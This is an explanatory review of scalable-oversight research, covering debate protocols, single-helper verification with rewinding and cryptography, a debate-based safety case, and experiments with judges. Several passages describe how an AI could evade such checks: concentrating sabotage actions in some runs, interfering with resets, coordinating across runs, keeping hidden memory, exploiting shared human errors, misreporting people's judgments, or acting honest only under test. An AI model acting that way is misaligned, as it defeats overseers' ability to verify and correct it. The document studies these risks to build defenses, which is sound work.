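If the payments for an argument with d levels are scaled so that the last stake is 1, the first stake is 1/ρ^d. The payment for Alice's initial answer is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and there are five levels. An honest Alice earns at least this much on average, because she receives the initial payment if Bob agrees with her and profits from his error if he doesn't.

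### Estimates that Alice cannot beat

In the example with eight intervals, equal chances work for Bob because Alice has no idea where the flaw is. Suppose instead that she habitually hides flaws in even-numbered intervals. She can then pick an odd-numbered interval, say that 7/8 is too low, and gain 1/8 every time. Bob can correct for this by giving the odd-numbered statements a 100% chance of being true and the even-numbered ones 75%. Alice's average gain then returns to zero unless she knows more about where the flaw is.

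The proof of soundness repeats this correction until Alice has no useful pattern left. Let x be a question, let z be a complete list of true-or-false answers to the subclaims, and let h(x) be the probabilities that Bob assigns to the possible lists. Bob's estimates must satisfy

|average of f(x, z, h(x)) with the true z − average with z drawn from h(x)| < δ

for every test f that Alice's knowledge makes cheap to carry out. The standard is a version of outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A weather forecaster who often predicts a 30% chance of rain meets it if rain falls on about 30% of those days, and also on about 30% of any large group of them that the tester knows how to pick out. She doesn't need to know on which days it will rain.

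The proof that suitable estimates exist uses online gradient descent, a method that repeatedly shifts a set of numbers to reduce the latest error. Bob starts by treating all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If some test can tell his estimates from the truth, he shifts his probabilities in the direction that removes the test's advantage, then adjusts them so that they still add up to 1. A standard theorem limits the number of shifts he needs, and this limit grows with 1/δ². Bob's finished strategy consists of all these shifts, and each one uses a test built from Alice's own strategy, so he needs more computing power than she does.

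Nobody could carry out this procedure for a hard problem. Each shift requires comparing Bob's estimates with the true answers, averaged over all the questions that might come up, and computing those answers takes exponential time. The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him another way.

### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 compares what an honest and a dishonest Alice can earn. Suppose her argument has d levels, q subclaims at each split, and a stability constant of ρ, and the question is n bits long.

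- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she has an honest strategy that earns at least about 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, against any Bob, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who limits her average earnings to about c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.

The Bob in the soundness guarantee is a circuit of size on the order of

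q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. The number η is the error that remains in Bob's defense, and he can reduce it by using a larger circuit. If Alice always answers wrongly, c is zero and she earns at most about η.

Theorem 6.2 applies this to training using a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays its best response. Alice commits first here because the proof constructs each Bob for a particular Alice. In every such equilibrium, and in close approximations to one, Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly.

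By the two guarantees, if Alice answers wrongly on a share g of questions, she earns at most about (1 − g)/ρ^(d+1) + η. She could earn 1/ρ^(d+1) by switching to honesty, so she gains by switching whenever g exceeds η·ρ^(d+1). To hold wrong answers to 1%, Bob's remaining error η must be at most a hundredth of the honest payoff. Because the bound on Bob's size scales with 1/η², it is then at least 10,000 times larger than if η equaled the honest payoff.

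Both theorems concern average payoffs. In a single debate, a dishonest Alice may guess correctly and come out ahead, so the judge can't tell from one debate's score whether her answer is right.

### Does the protocol save any work?

The protocol was meant to let debaters avoid writing out a complete argument, which has q^d parts if each claim splits into q subclaims over d levels. Bob's circuit should therefore be much smaller than q^d. The following comparison is calculated from the formula in Theorem 6.1 and does not appear in the paper.

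For the theorem to separate honesty from lying, η must be below 1/ρ^(d+1). Since the size of Bob's circuit grows with 1/η², it must grow at least as fast as

ρ^(2(d+1)).

Each extra level multiplies this by ρ² and the size of the full argument by q, so Bob can save work on long arguments only if ρ² is less than q. In the drug example, ρ² is 16, so Alice must split each claim into at least 17 subclaims. But the formula also contains the factor 2^(3q), which for q = 17 is 2^51, or more than 2 quadrillion.

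With 17 subclaims and five levels, the complete argument has about 1.4 million parts. The formula allows Bob a circuit of about 10^25 gates, even if we leave out n and assume that the theorem's unstated constant is 1. Checking every part would take him far less computation. On the same assumptions, his bound stays above the size of the full argument until there are about 900 levels.

Splitting a claim into more subclaims saves more per level, but it also increases 2^(3q). With ρ = 4, the best choice is about 42 subclaims per split, and the saving begins only for arguments with more than 10^170 parts. Even if the evidence at every level is unanimous, a majority vote has a stability constant of 2, and the saving begins at about 10^35 parts.

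These figures are upper bounds on what Bob needs. In the example with eight intervals, he could make a sensible estimate with almost no work. A better proof might also make the bounds much smaller. For an argument with ten levels, 100 subclaims per split and ρ = 4, which has 10^20 parts, removing the factor 2^(3q) would reduce Bob's circuit to about 1.8 × 10^17 gates, less than 1/500 of the number of parts. As it stands, the theorem shows that the protocol can reward honesty, but it doesn't show that the protocol takes less computation than checking the whole argument for any task of realistic size.

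### True arguments that earn nothing

The protocol needs stability only for completeness. If Alice lies, Bob can hold down her payoff whether or not her argument is stable. If she tells the truth but has only an unstable argument, she may earn almost nothing, even though her answer is correct. If her average payoff stays below what an honest prover with a stable argument would earn, developers can tell that training hasn't produced such a prover.

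The interval example shows how much this can exclude. Suppose the 600-digit number is prime, and Alice honestly argues that none of the eight intervals contains a factor. All eight statements must hold, so ρ is 8, the number of subclaims. The estimates that protected an honest Bob from a lying Alice now protect him just as well when he lies. He can insist that the number is composite and give each statement a 1/8 chance of being false. His estimate is off by only 12.5 percentage points on any interval Alice picks, and the error shrinks by a factor of eight each time she splits again. With about 330 levels, her guaranteed payoff is around 10^−300 of the largest stake.

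Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, noted in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the 2025 version's definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The revised definition allows such arguments and gives them a constant of ρ = q, but ρ² is then larger than q, so the guaranteed bound on Bob's computation grows faster than the argument.

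In the same thread, Jacob Pfau suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments probably hadn't realized that such arguments threaten only completeness, so the result should be important news to them. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is doing this without rejecting good arguments, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

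Barnes would like a protocol that also accepts long, unstable arguments when the debaters would quickly notice a flaw. For example, in a proof that a primality test works, a mathematician can often tell at once whether a proposed lemma is true. In prover-estimator debate, Alice gains nothing from flaws being easy to notice, because the protocol's guarantee depends only on how errors in the subclaims affect the conclusion.

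Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument. Irving explained in the same discussion why the theorem needs this condition. The sumcheck protocol extends an oracle's answers to a polynomial, which spreads the effect of one bad answer over nearly all the polynomial's values. Doing the same here would make almost any argument look well supported. But when the oracle is a person's judgment, even the AI can't work out those values, so they are useless as subclaims.

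### Which open questions survive the revision?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists ten open questions about improving debate, most of them about this protocol. It wrote the list for the 2025 version, so the revision has changed some of the questions.

One was whether the preprint had the right definition of stability. It didn't, and the marginal version's link to fractional block sensitivity is a good sign, since complexity theorists had already studied that quantity for other reasons. The same item includes a question that is still open, whether constructing Bob requires an exponential-time procedure. AISI thinks it probably does, and would like either a proof or natural assumptions that would make a polynomial-time procedure possible.

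Another question is whether any of the factors in Bob's cost can be removed. The revision makes this question more important, because 2^(3q) is large enough to cancel the saving. Li and colleagues settled part of it by proving that some growth with ρ^d is unavoidable when human judgment is a black box, but the bound for prover-estimator debate grows roughly with the square of ρ^d. In their simpler protocol, Bob only has to choose a subclaim with a reasonable chance of being false, which he can do efficiently, so he may not need estimates that withstand every test.

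AISI also pointed out that most real arguments have at least one step on which everything depends. For example, Alice may have to settle what a question means before she presents any evidence. The 2025 theorems treated such steps as known to everyone, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. The revised definition allows an argument to include them, but they raise its stability constant. If the drug argument also needs one essential assumption, its constant rises from 4 to 5. For five levels with such an assumption at each, ρ^(2(d+1)) becomes about 15 times larger. AISI suspects that accidental mistakes do less damage at these steps than deliberate ones, and is looking for a proof that ruling out deliberate mistakes requires less stability.

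Under the revised protocol, Alice still needs accurate answers to know which of Bob's estimates to challenge, and Bob still needs more computing power than she does. Unlike in the original debate game, Bob can't make counterarguments of his own. AISI would like a protocol that restores them, and perhaps cross-examination, without bringing back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

AISI's agenda also covers questions whose answers the debaters can't establish with confidence. Theorem 6.1 gives no useful guarantee about Alice's answers to these. AISI suggests aiming for honesty instead of correctness, so that Alice would at least give her best guess. Its first attempt at defining honesty is that no small circuit built from the model's own knowledge should be much better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. If Alice's mistakes met this condition, she couldn't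 have used a small computation to recognize them. Nobody has yet shown whether this weaker goal would allow less stable arguments or a smaller Bob.

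## Can the judge do without an honest helper?

A judge can do without an honest helper if the verdict never depends on just a few of the human answers behind it. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that under this condition a judge can check a single untrusted helper by asking people a small number of questions.

Guan and colleagues were looking for an alternative to debate, which needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. The need for a truthful model worries them most. They add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted, which is also when a truthful opponent is hardest to count on.

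No protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle, so without an honest opponent the judge can no longer efficiently check some problems. Chen and colleagues restrict the computation and assume nothing about the helper's motives.

### Verdicts that survive some false answers

Suppose a city receives 10,000 letters about a planned bus depot, and an AI helper claims that noise is the main objection in most of them. An official could read any letter and judge whether noise is its main objection. She would answer "noise" for only 4,500 of them. To support its claim, the helper must produce a record with at least 5,001 "noise" answers, so at least 501 of those answers are false.

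The judge picks 59 letters at random and asks the official about each. If more than 5% of the recorded answers are false, the chance that all 59 checks miss them is less than 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. 59 checks would still be enough for a million letters with the same proportions. With 90 checks, the chance of missing every false answer falls below 1%.

In general, let C be a program that asks an oracle questions, let x be its input, and let w be a record of answers. Write C(x, w) for the program's output when it takes its answers from w, and C^O(x) for its output when the oracle answers. The program is ε-robust on x if

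C(x, w) = C^O(x) for every w in which at most a share ε of the answers are false.

An answer counts as false only if it differs from the oracle's answer to the program's question at that point. If one early false answer changes the program's later questions, but every answer to those questions is true, the record contains only one false answer.

Chen and colleagues require a program to be robust on every possible input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input in question. Even a simple majority count fails the stricter test, because some batch of letters could be almost evenly split.

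Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, so a verdict that changes when a few of their answers change wouldn't mean much.

### Why spot checks alone are not enough

In the example with the letters, the judge could take a random sample and ignore the helper. A helper becomes useful when the program does more with the answers, and then the judge has more to check.

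Suppose the program first finds out whether noise or cost is the more common objection, then asks an engineer whether each of the plan's 1,000 measures would reduce that problem. Cost is more common, but the helper fills in the second part of the record with questions about noise. Every answer in the record can be true, so every spot check passes. The judge can't tell that the engineer was asked the wrong questions without knowing the answers for all 10,000 letters.

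The judge can avoid reading the whole record by using an interactive proof of proximity, in which it reads only a few positions of a long text with a helper's assistance. The judge is required to reject only if the text is far from every valid one, meaning that more than a share ε of its positions would have to change to make it valid. Robustness ensures that if the helper's verdict is false, the true record differs in more than a share ε of its positions from any record that would support the verdict.

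However, a proof of proximity assumes that the text is already written down, and here the helper holds it and could make up each entry when asked. If the program's questions don't depend on earlier answers, the judge can deal with this by checking the requested answers with the oracle and using an ordinary interactive proof to check that the questions are the right ones. Working out those questions doesn't involve the oracle, so methods such as the sumcheck protocol apply.

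When questions do depend on earlier answers, the judge needs a second proof of proximity, which shows that the engineer's questions follow from the record about the letters. But this proof guarantees only that the questions follow from *some* record close to the true one. If the letters were almost evenly split, a few changes to the record could make either noise or cost the more common objection. The helper could then answer some of the judge's requests as if noise were more common and others as if cost were.

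Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums, which the helper must send at the start. A checksum is a short summary that no two different records close to the true one share. For example, if a record of yes-or-no answers may differ from the true one in at most one place, the sum of the positions of the "yes" answers is a suitable checksum. Changing answer 7 from "no" to "yes" raises the sum by 7, and no other single change does. Each proof of proximity must also show that the record matches its checksum, so the helper has to stick to one version throughout.

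The more false answers a record may contain, the longer its checksum must be. This is one reason the protocol still requires a fair amount of work from the judge.

### Four protocols with one helper

The table below compares Chen and colleagues' four protocols. The program makes ℓ queries to the oracle, its circuit has D layers, and its input has n bits. In the second row, the queries come in d stages, and the queries in each stage may depend on answers from earlier stages. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ.

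| Type of computation | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the oracle | Rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of answers | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | D | any cheater |
| Robust, questions in d stages | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | dD | any cheater |
| Robust, using cryptography | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | fixed number | polynomial-time cheaters |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | n | 1 | log n | polynomial-time cheaters |

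The entries leave out constant factors, most logarithmic factors and the length of the questions.

The term εℓD in the first two rows limits how much time the judge can save. For a million questions and ε = 5%, εℓ is 50,000, so the term is 50,000 times the number of layers. The judge can reduce it by asking people more questions. A program robust to 5% false answers is also robust to 0.1%, so the judge can use ε = 0.1%, which lowers εℓ to 1,000 but raises 1/ε from 20 to 1,000.

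Cryptography removes the term. The helper sends a hash of its whole record, which fixes every stage at once, and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the record leads to the claimed verdict. The judge then has the helper reveal 2/ε random entries and checks them with the oracle. For ε = 5%, the judge checks 40 entries, and the chance of missing every false answer is about 13%. Under the theorem, a cheater could still succeed up to half the time in one run, so the judge would repeat the protocol.

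The program doesn't have to be robust if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the oracle maps z to z² modulo 101, and the program queries it at 3 and then 5. The helper writes the queries as a polynomial G(i) = 2i + 1, with G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, and the answers as F(i) = (2i + 1)², with F(1) = 9 and F(2) = 25. It then commits to both polynomials cryptographically and proves that the program reaches the claimed verdict with these queries and answers.

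The judge picks a random number, say 10. The helper reveals that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 37, and the judge asks the oracle about 21. The answer is 441, which is 37 modulo 101, so the judge accepts. If the helper had claimed that the first answer was 10 instead of 9, it would have had to commit to a different polynomial of degree at most 2. That polynomial would agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points, so a single question would expose the lie about 98% of the time.

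The judge's query, 21, is not one the program made, so the protocol works for a database extended to a polynomial but not for a person's judgment. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step toward handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

### Restoring the helper to a saved state

Guan and colleagues make the robust case more efficient with what they call rewindable interactive proofs, which rely on the helper being software. The judge can save the helper's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. The helper then has no memory of the first question, so it can't tailor its second answer to the first.

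Cross-examination uses the same ability, but the questions come from an opponent who knows where the lie is. In a rewindable proof, the judge chooses the questions at random and needs no opponent.

The protocol has three steps:

1. The helper runs the program and records the value of every gate in its circuit, including all the oracle's answers. It encodes this record so that any two different records would differ in a large share of positions. It doesn't send the encoded text, which may be enormous.
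2. The judge checks that the text is close to the encoding of a valid run that ends in the claimed verdict. Whenever it needs a symbol, it restores the helper to the moment when the text was complete and asks for that symbol alone.
3. The judge picks a few of the program's oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer from the text, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

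The helper's state at that moment determines every symbol, so the text is fixed. The record also includes the steps the program took to arrive at each question, so a helper that replaces cost with noise in the second stage fails the check in step 2.

A cheating helper can succeed in three ways. The judge may fail to notice that the text doesn't encode a valid run, which happens with probability at most 1/12. The judge may recover a wrong entry, also with probability at most 1/12. Or the text may encode a valid run based on false answers, and the judge's sample may miss all of them. A sample of (ln 6)/ε questions, or 36 for ε = 5%, keeps this last probability below 1/6. The helper therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/3, whatever its computing power.

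For a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, the costs, apart from logarithmic factors, are:

- n + m + 1/ε for the judge's time
- 1/ε questions to the oracle
- n + m + S + 1/ε for the honest helper's time

Unlike in Chen and colleagues' protocols for unlimited cheaters, the judge's time does not depend on the number of layers or on how many questions the program asks. But the judge must first read the whole circuit once, which takes time proportional to S. This preprocessing saves time only if the judge checks the same program on many inputs.

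The judge could also keep the text fixed by repeating a random question to a second helper, as in the proof of MIP = NEXP. But if it asks 80 questions and repeats only one, the guaranteed chance of catching a cheater falls from two-thirds to less than 1%. Restoring a saved state avoids this loss.

The guarantee fails if the helper can store anything outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file or send a message to another program could keep a record of earlier questions. The judge must also control the machine that runs the model, and a customer using a model over the internet normally doesn't. Each restoration also requires copying the model's state, and Guan and colleagues don't count that work.

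### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the MNIST images from Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. The oracle was a neural network like the judge in that experiment, rather than a person. The program ran this network on many random sets of six pixels from one image, each time to test for a particular digit, and took the majority result. They used 50 images and up to 2^26 (about 67 million) sets of pixels. They set the chance of accepting a false result below 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

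| Program's oracle questions | Judge's oracle questions | Judge's time | Helper's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 (about 66,000) | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 2^22 (about 4 million) | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

All figures are medians, and times are multiples of the program's direct running time. Checking becomes faster than running the program at about seven million questions. The number of questions the judge asks barely changes, because the median program stayed robust to about 31% false answers at every size.

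The times understate the possible benefit because the researchers had calculated the network's answers in advance, so the program only had to look them up. If a person needed several minutes for each answer, asking 76 questions instead of 256 would already be worthwhile.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the judge needed a helper. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority, the judge could have estimated the result by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. They also chose images for which the program was robust to at least 12.5% false answers at the smallest size. The results therefore show how much work the protocol takes, but not how often real oversight tasks would be robust enough for it.

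A second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on a computation without an oracle. Flock, a recent proof system, proves the results of many runs of a hash function called BLAKE3. Guan and colleagues kept its underlying proof but replaced the cryptographic commitments with rewinding, which made the helper 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest test, the helper's time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

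The helper saves time because it doesn't have to hash the text or finish encoding the parts the judge never asks about. The rewinding version also aims for lower security. A cheater using Flock can retry in private until the hash function produces convenient challenges, but a rewound helper gets only one attempt, in front of the judge.

### Is cryptography still a safe alternative?

Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography partly because existing SNARGs can't handle oracles, even in robust computations, and partly because they distrust the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. Their main evidence for this distrust is the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which has gained support since OpenAI announced it in October 2026.

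Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours of OpenAI's. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Enter.co reports that the leaders of the independent review, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, asked for all the raw data and warned people not to treat their involvement as certification.

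By November, some specialists were already treating ETH as false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with an older, weaker conjecture that would still rule out much faster algorithms for 3-SAT. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) reopens a question that researchers had settled by assuming ETH. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), from the same month, still says only that the two companies "claim to refute" ETH.

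Even if the refutation is correct, it has little direct effect on the protocols in this section. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same grid-based type would beat existing methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Chen and colleagues' cryptographic protocols assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can break certain hash functions or, for low-degree oracles, solve a lattice problem. The new 3-SAT algorithms take much longer than polynomial time, so they don't contradict either assumption. Williams asked OpenAI whether the result affected encryption, and Tamindir reports that the company had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

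The elliptic-curve attack that Guan and colleagues also cite appears in a preprint dated 28 October 2026. The attack wouldn't affect Chen and colleagues' protocols, which don't use elliptic curves.

The case for avoiding cryptography therefore rests less on these results than on what they suggest about future ones. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* describes Williams as a longtime skeptic of ETH, but Paturi, who helped formulate it, was surprised. Tamindir also mentions that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model developed an attack on a simplified version of the encryption standard AES in July 2026. A judge who relies on cryptography must trust that the helper hasn't found an attack nobody else knows about. A judge who relies on rewinding must instead trust that the helper has no hidden memory. Engineers can at least check for hidden memory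 by inspecting the machine's storage and network connections, though they might miss something.

### Which tasks are robust?

Many tasks that motivate work on oversight are not robust. In the contract of 1,000 clauses, a dishonest helper can hide the bad clause with one false answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. If the only evidence of a violation is on one page, one false answer can hide it. An honest opponent in a debate would point to the clause or the page.

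Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to formalise this. Redundancy protects against people's occasional mistakes, but it doesn't work for the contract, because a dishonest helper can concentrate its false answers on a single clause. Suppose 21 people judge each clause and all of them would reject clause 637. The helper now has to falsify 11 of 21,000 answers, or about 0.05%, a smaller share than before. The judge would need about 2,100 random checks for a two-in-three chance of finding a false one.

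Tasks that combine many pieces of evidence are better candidates. A review of 1,000 studies is robust if changing any 50 of the decisions about them would not change its conclusion. But if one early question determines which studies count, such as whether to include those on children, a false answer to it could change the conclusion.

The judge may also not know whether a task is robust on a particular input. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers calculated this from the network's answers to all the questions, which is the work a judge is trying to avoid. For a simple count, the judge can demand a margin instead. To accept the claim that most of the 10,000 letters object to noise, it could require the record to show at least 5,500 that do. A false claim would then require at least 500 false answers, and 59 checks would probably find one. However, an honest helper couldn't prove a true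 claim if the real number were 5,200.

Without such a margin, a judge who wrongly assumes robustness may accept false claims. Wrongly assuming stability in prover-estimator debate is less risky, because an unstable argument only prevents an honest prover from being rewarded.

Developers can test for robustness more directly than for honesty. They could collect every human answer for a sample of tasks and see how many answers would have to change to reverse each verdict. It is harder to test whether one of two debaters will always expose the other's lies, because a debater may be honest in tests and stay silent when it matters.

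## What must be true of people and training for the theorems to apply?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues, sets out what an AI company would have to show to argue that an AI agent trained through debate won't sabotage the company's own research. In the scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

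| Claim | What must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced near-optimal debaters | Good debaters of realistic size exist, and training finds them | Incomplete theorems, and no guarantee about training |
| Near-optimal debaters are nearly always right | Debate gives the same verdict as a full check of every argument, and people answer the questions in that check correctly | Incomplete theorems; trial debates could test people's answers |
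| The agent stays as accurate in use | The company puts every answer and action through debate and keeps retraining the agent | Follows from the set-up if retraining is frequent enough |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run | Would need a study of possible attacks |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. The argument also covers only low-stakes work, where a few errors can't do much harm.

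Even there, a low average error rate may not be enough. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions. If the bad actions fall at random, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in 10^18. If the agent can concentrate them in some runs, up to one run in five could contain 50 with the same 1% average. Resetting the data centre makes such planning harder, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because the same model carries them all out.

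### Are people right about the small questions?

AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. This can work even if people make some mistakes, but whether they make the same mistakes matters a great deal.

Suppose each of nine lawyers misjudges one clause in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about a clause less than 0.1% of the time. If all nine misread the same clauses, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and asking more lawyers doesn't help.

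Debate can make shared mistakes more damaging. Even if lawyers misread only one type of clause in a thousand, a lying Alice can make the false step of her argument depend on a clause of that type. Bob finds the step and disputes it, the judge asks the lawyers, and they side with Alice. Training then rewards her for the lie every time. Random mistakes would roughly cancel out, because they would sometimes reward her and sometimes punish her.

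In practice, a model that predicts people's answers would do most of the judging, so the company would also have to show that the model's predictions are accurate. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people on mathematics and other subjects with known answers, although the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. They also warn that the judging model might deliberately misreport what people think, perhaps to help the model being trained.

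Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes letting Bob overrule some of the human answers. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace people's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up no more than this share.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong, so Alice loses as she would if people made no mistakes. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument survives every change he is allowed to make. For example, if she truthfully claims that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are good, Bob could win by rejecting just one. The rule, like the protocols with a single helper, therefore works only for robust arguments.

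Bob's set may be far too large to write down. Irving suggests asking a saved copy of Bob whether a given question is in the set, as in cross-examination, and testing the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

A harder problem is deciding which set of questions ε should be measured over. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary work, but debaters trained to win may steer almost every debate toward questions in that 1%. Developers can see which questions trained debaters send to the judge, but they can't assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

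In a comment on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that Bob might also be able to use his whole allowance on one topic. If fewer than 1% of all questions concern leases, for example, he could overrule every answer about leases. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little. He accepted that this wasn't a great option, since it bases the safety margin on what the system can tolerate and still be useful rather than on how often people are wrong.

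### Can people carry out the checks?

Most of the protocols so far use an algorithm as the judge and treat human answers as the standard of truth. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc make a person the judge and allow for her mistakes.

The main example is an organiser who checks an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. She lists every requirement, for example, that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she picks one at random, the AI system points to the relevant records, and she compares them. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails.

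Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest chance that she performs a check correctly. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

She accepts once the product of these numbers over all rounds is no more than δ, the chance of error she will tolerate. A false claim then succeeds with probability at most δ, whatever the AI system does. A true claim succeeds with probability at least the product of a × c over all rounds, where a is the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer.

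If there are 100 requirements, q is 99%. With c = 90% and δ = 5%, she needs 332 checks. But even if the AI system always answers well, the theorem's lower bound on a true claim's chance of passing them all is then less than one in 10^15. Each extra check makes true claims, as well as false ones, less likely to pass.

Stronger checks allow a wider range in the number of checks per review. In another of the paper's examples, q is 20%, and the person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. Any review of 2 to 11 checks keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%.

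Several easy checks can be safer than one difficult, complete check. To verify the product of two matrices, a person can multiply them again, or multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. A wrong product passes this quicker test at most half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about effort and difficulty, the false acceptance rate is 6.2% for full multiplication and 3.3% for five quick tests, so only the quick tests meet a 5% target. Full multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as difficult as assumed.

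The value of c is hard to establish because it must hold whatever the AI system does. A dishonest system could give accurate answers but present them so confusingly that people misread them. A study showing that people get 95% of checks right on average wouldn't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested their method on people.

### What have experiments with judges found?

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Zhang and colleagues report that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

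Buhl and colleagues note that most debate experiments used simple protocols and questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. The debaters therefore had more information than the judge, but not necessarily more skill. The benefits of debate hadn't carried over to experiments in which the debaters and the judge had similar information, which are closer to the case of an expert system and a less capable judge.

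An adviser who is wrong half the time also sets an easy baseline, because a judge who always trusts it scores only 50%. Real models are right more often, so people may be tempted to trust them without checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model.

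| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who could question the model | 69% |
| The same, after reading its arguments for both options | 73% |

People who could question the model scored lower than they would have by accepting its answers. Reading arguments for both sides brought them close to the model's score, but not above it.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban over several weeks. The freelancers read answers written by GPT-4 and researched them online. Half also received research suggestions from the same model but did no better overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

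The researchers also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. This suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can raise scores, but it stops providing oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

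Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models, with one model defending its answer and another, usually weaker, model questioning it. They used the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from the even harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the judge accepted the helper's first answer unchanged.

| Questions | Helper | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
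|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% (3 of 8) | 57.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

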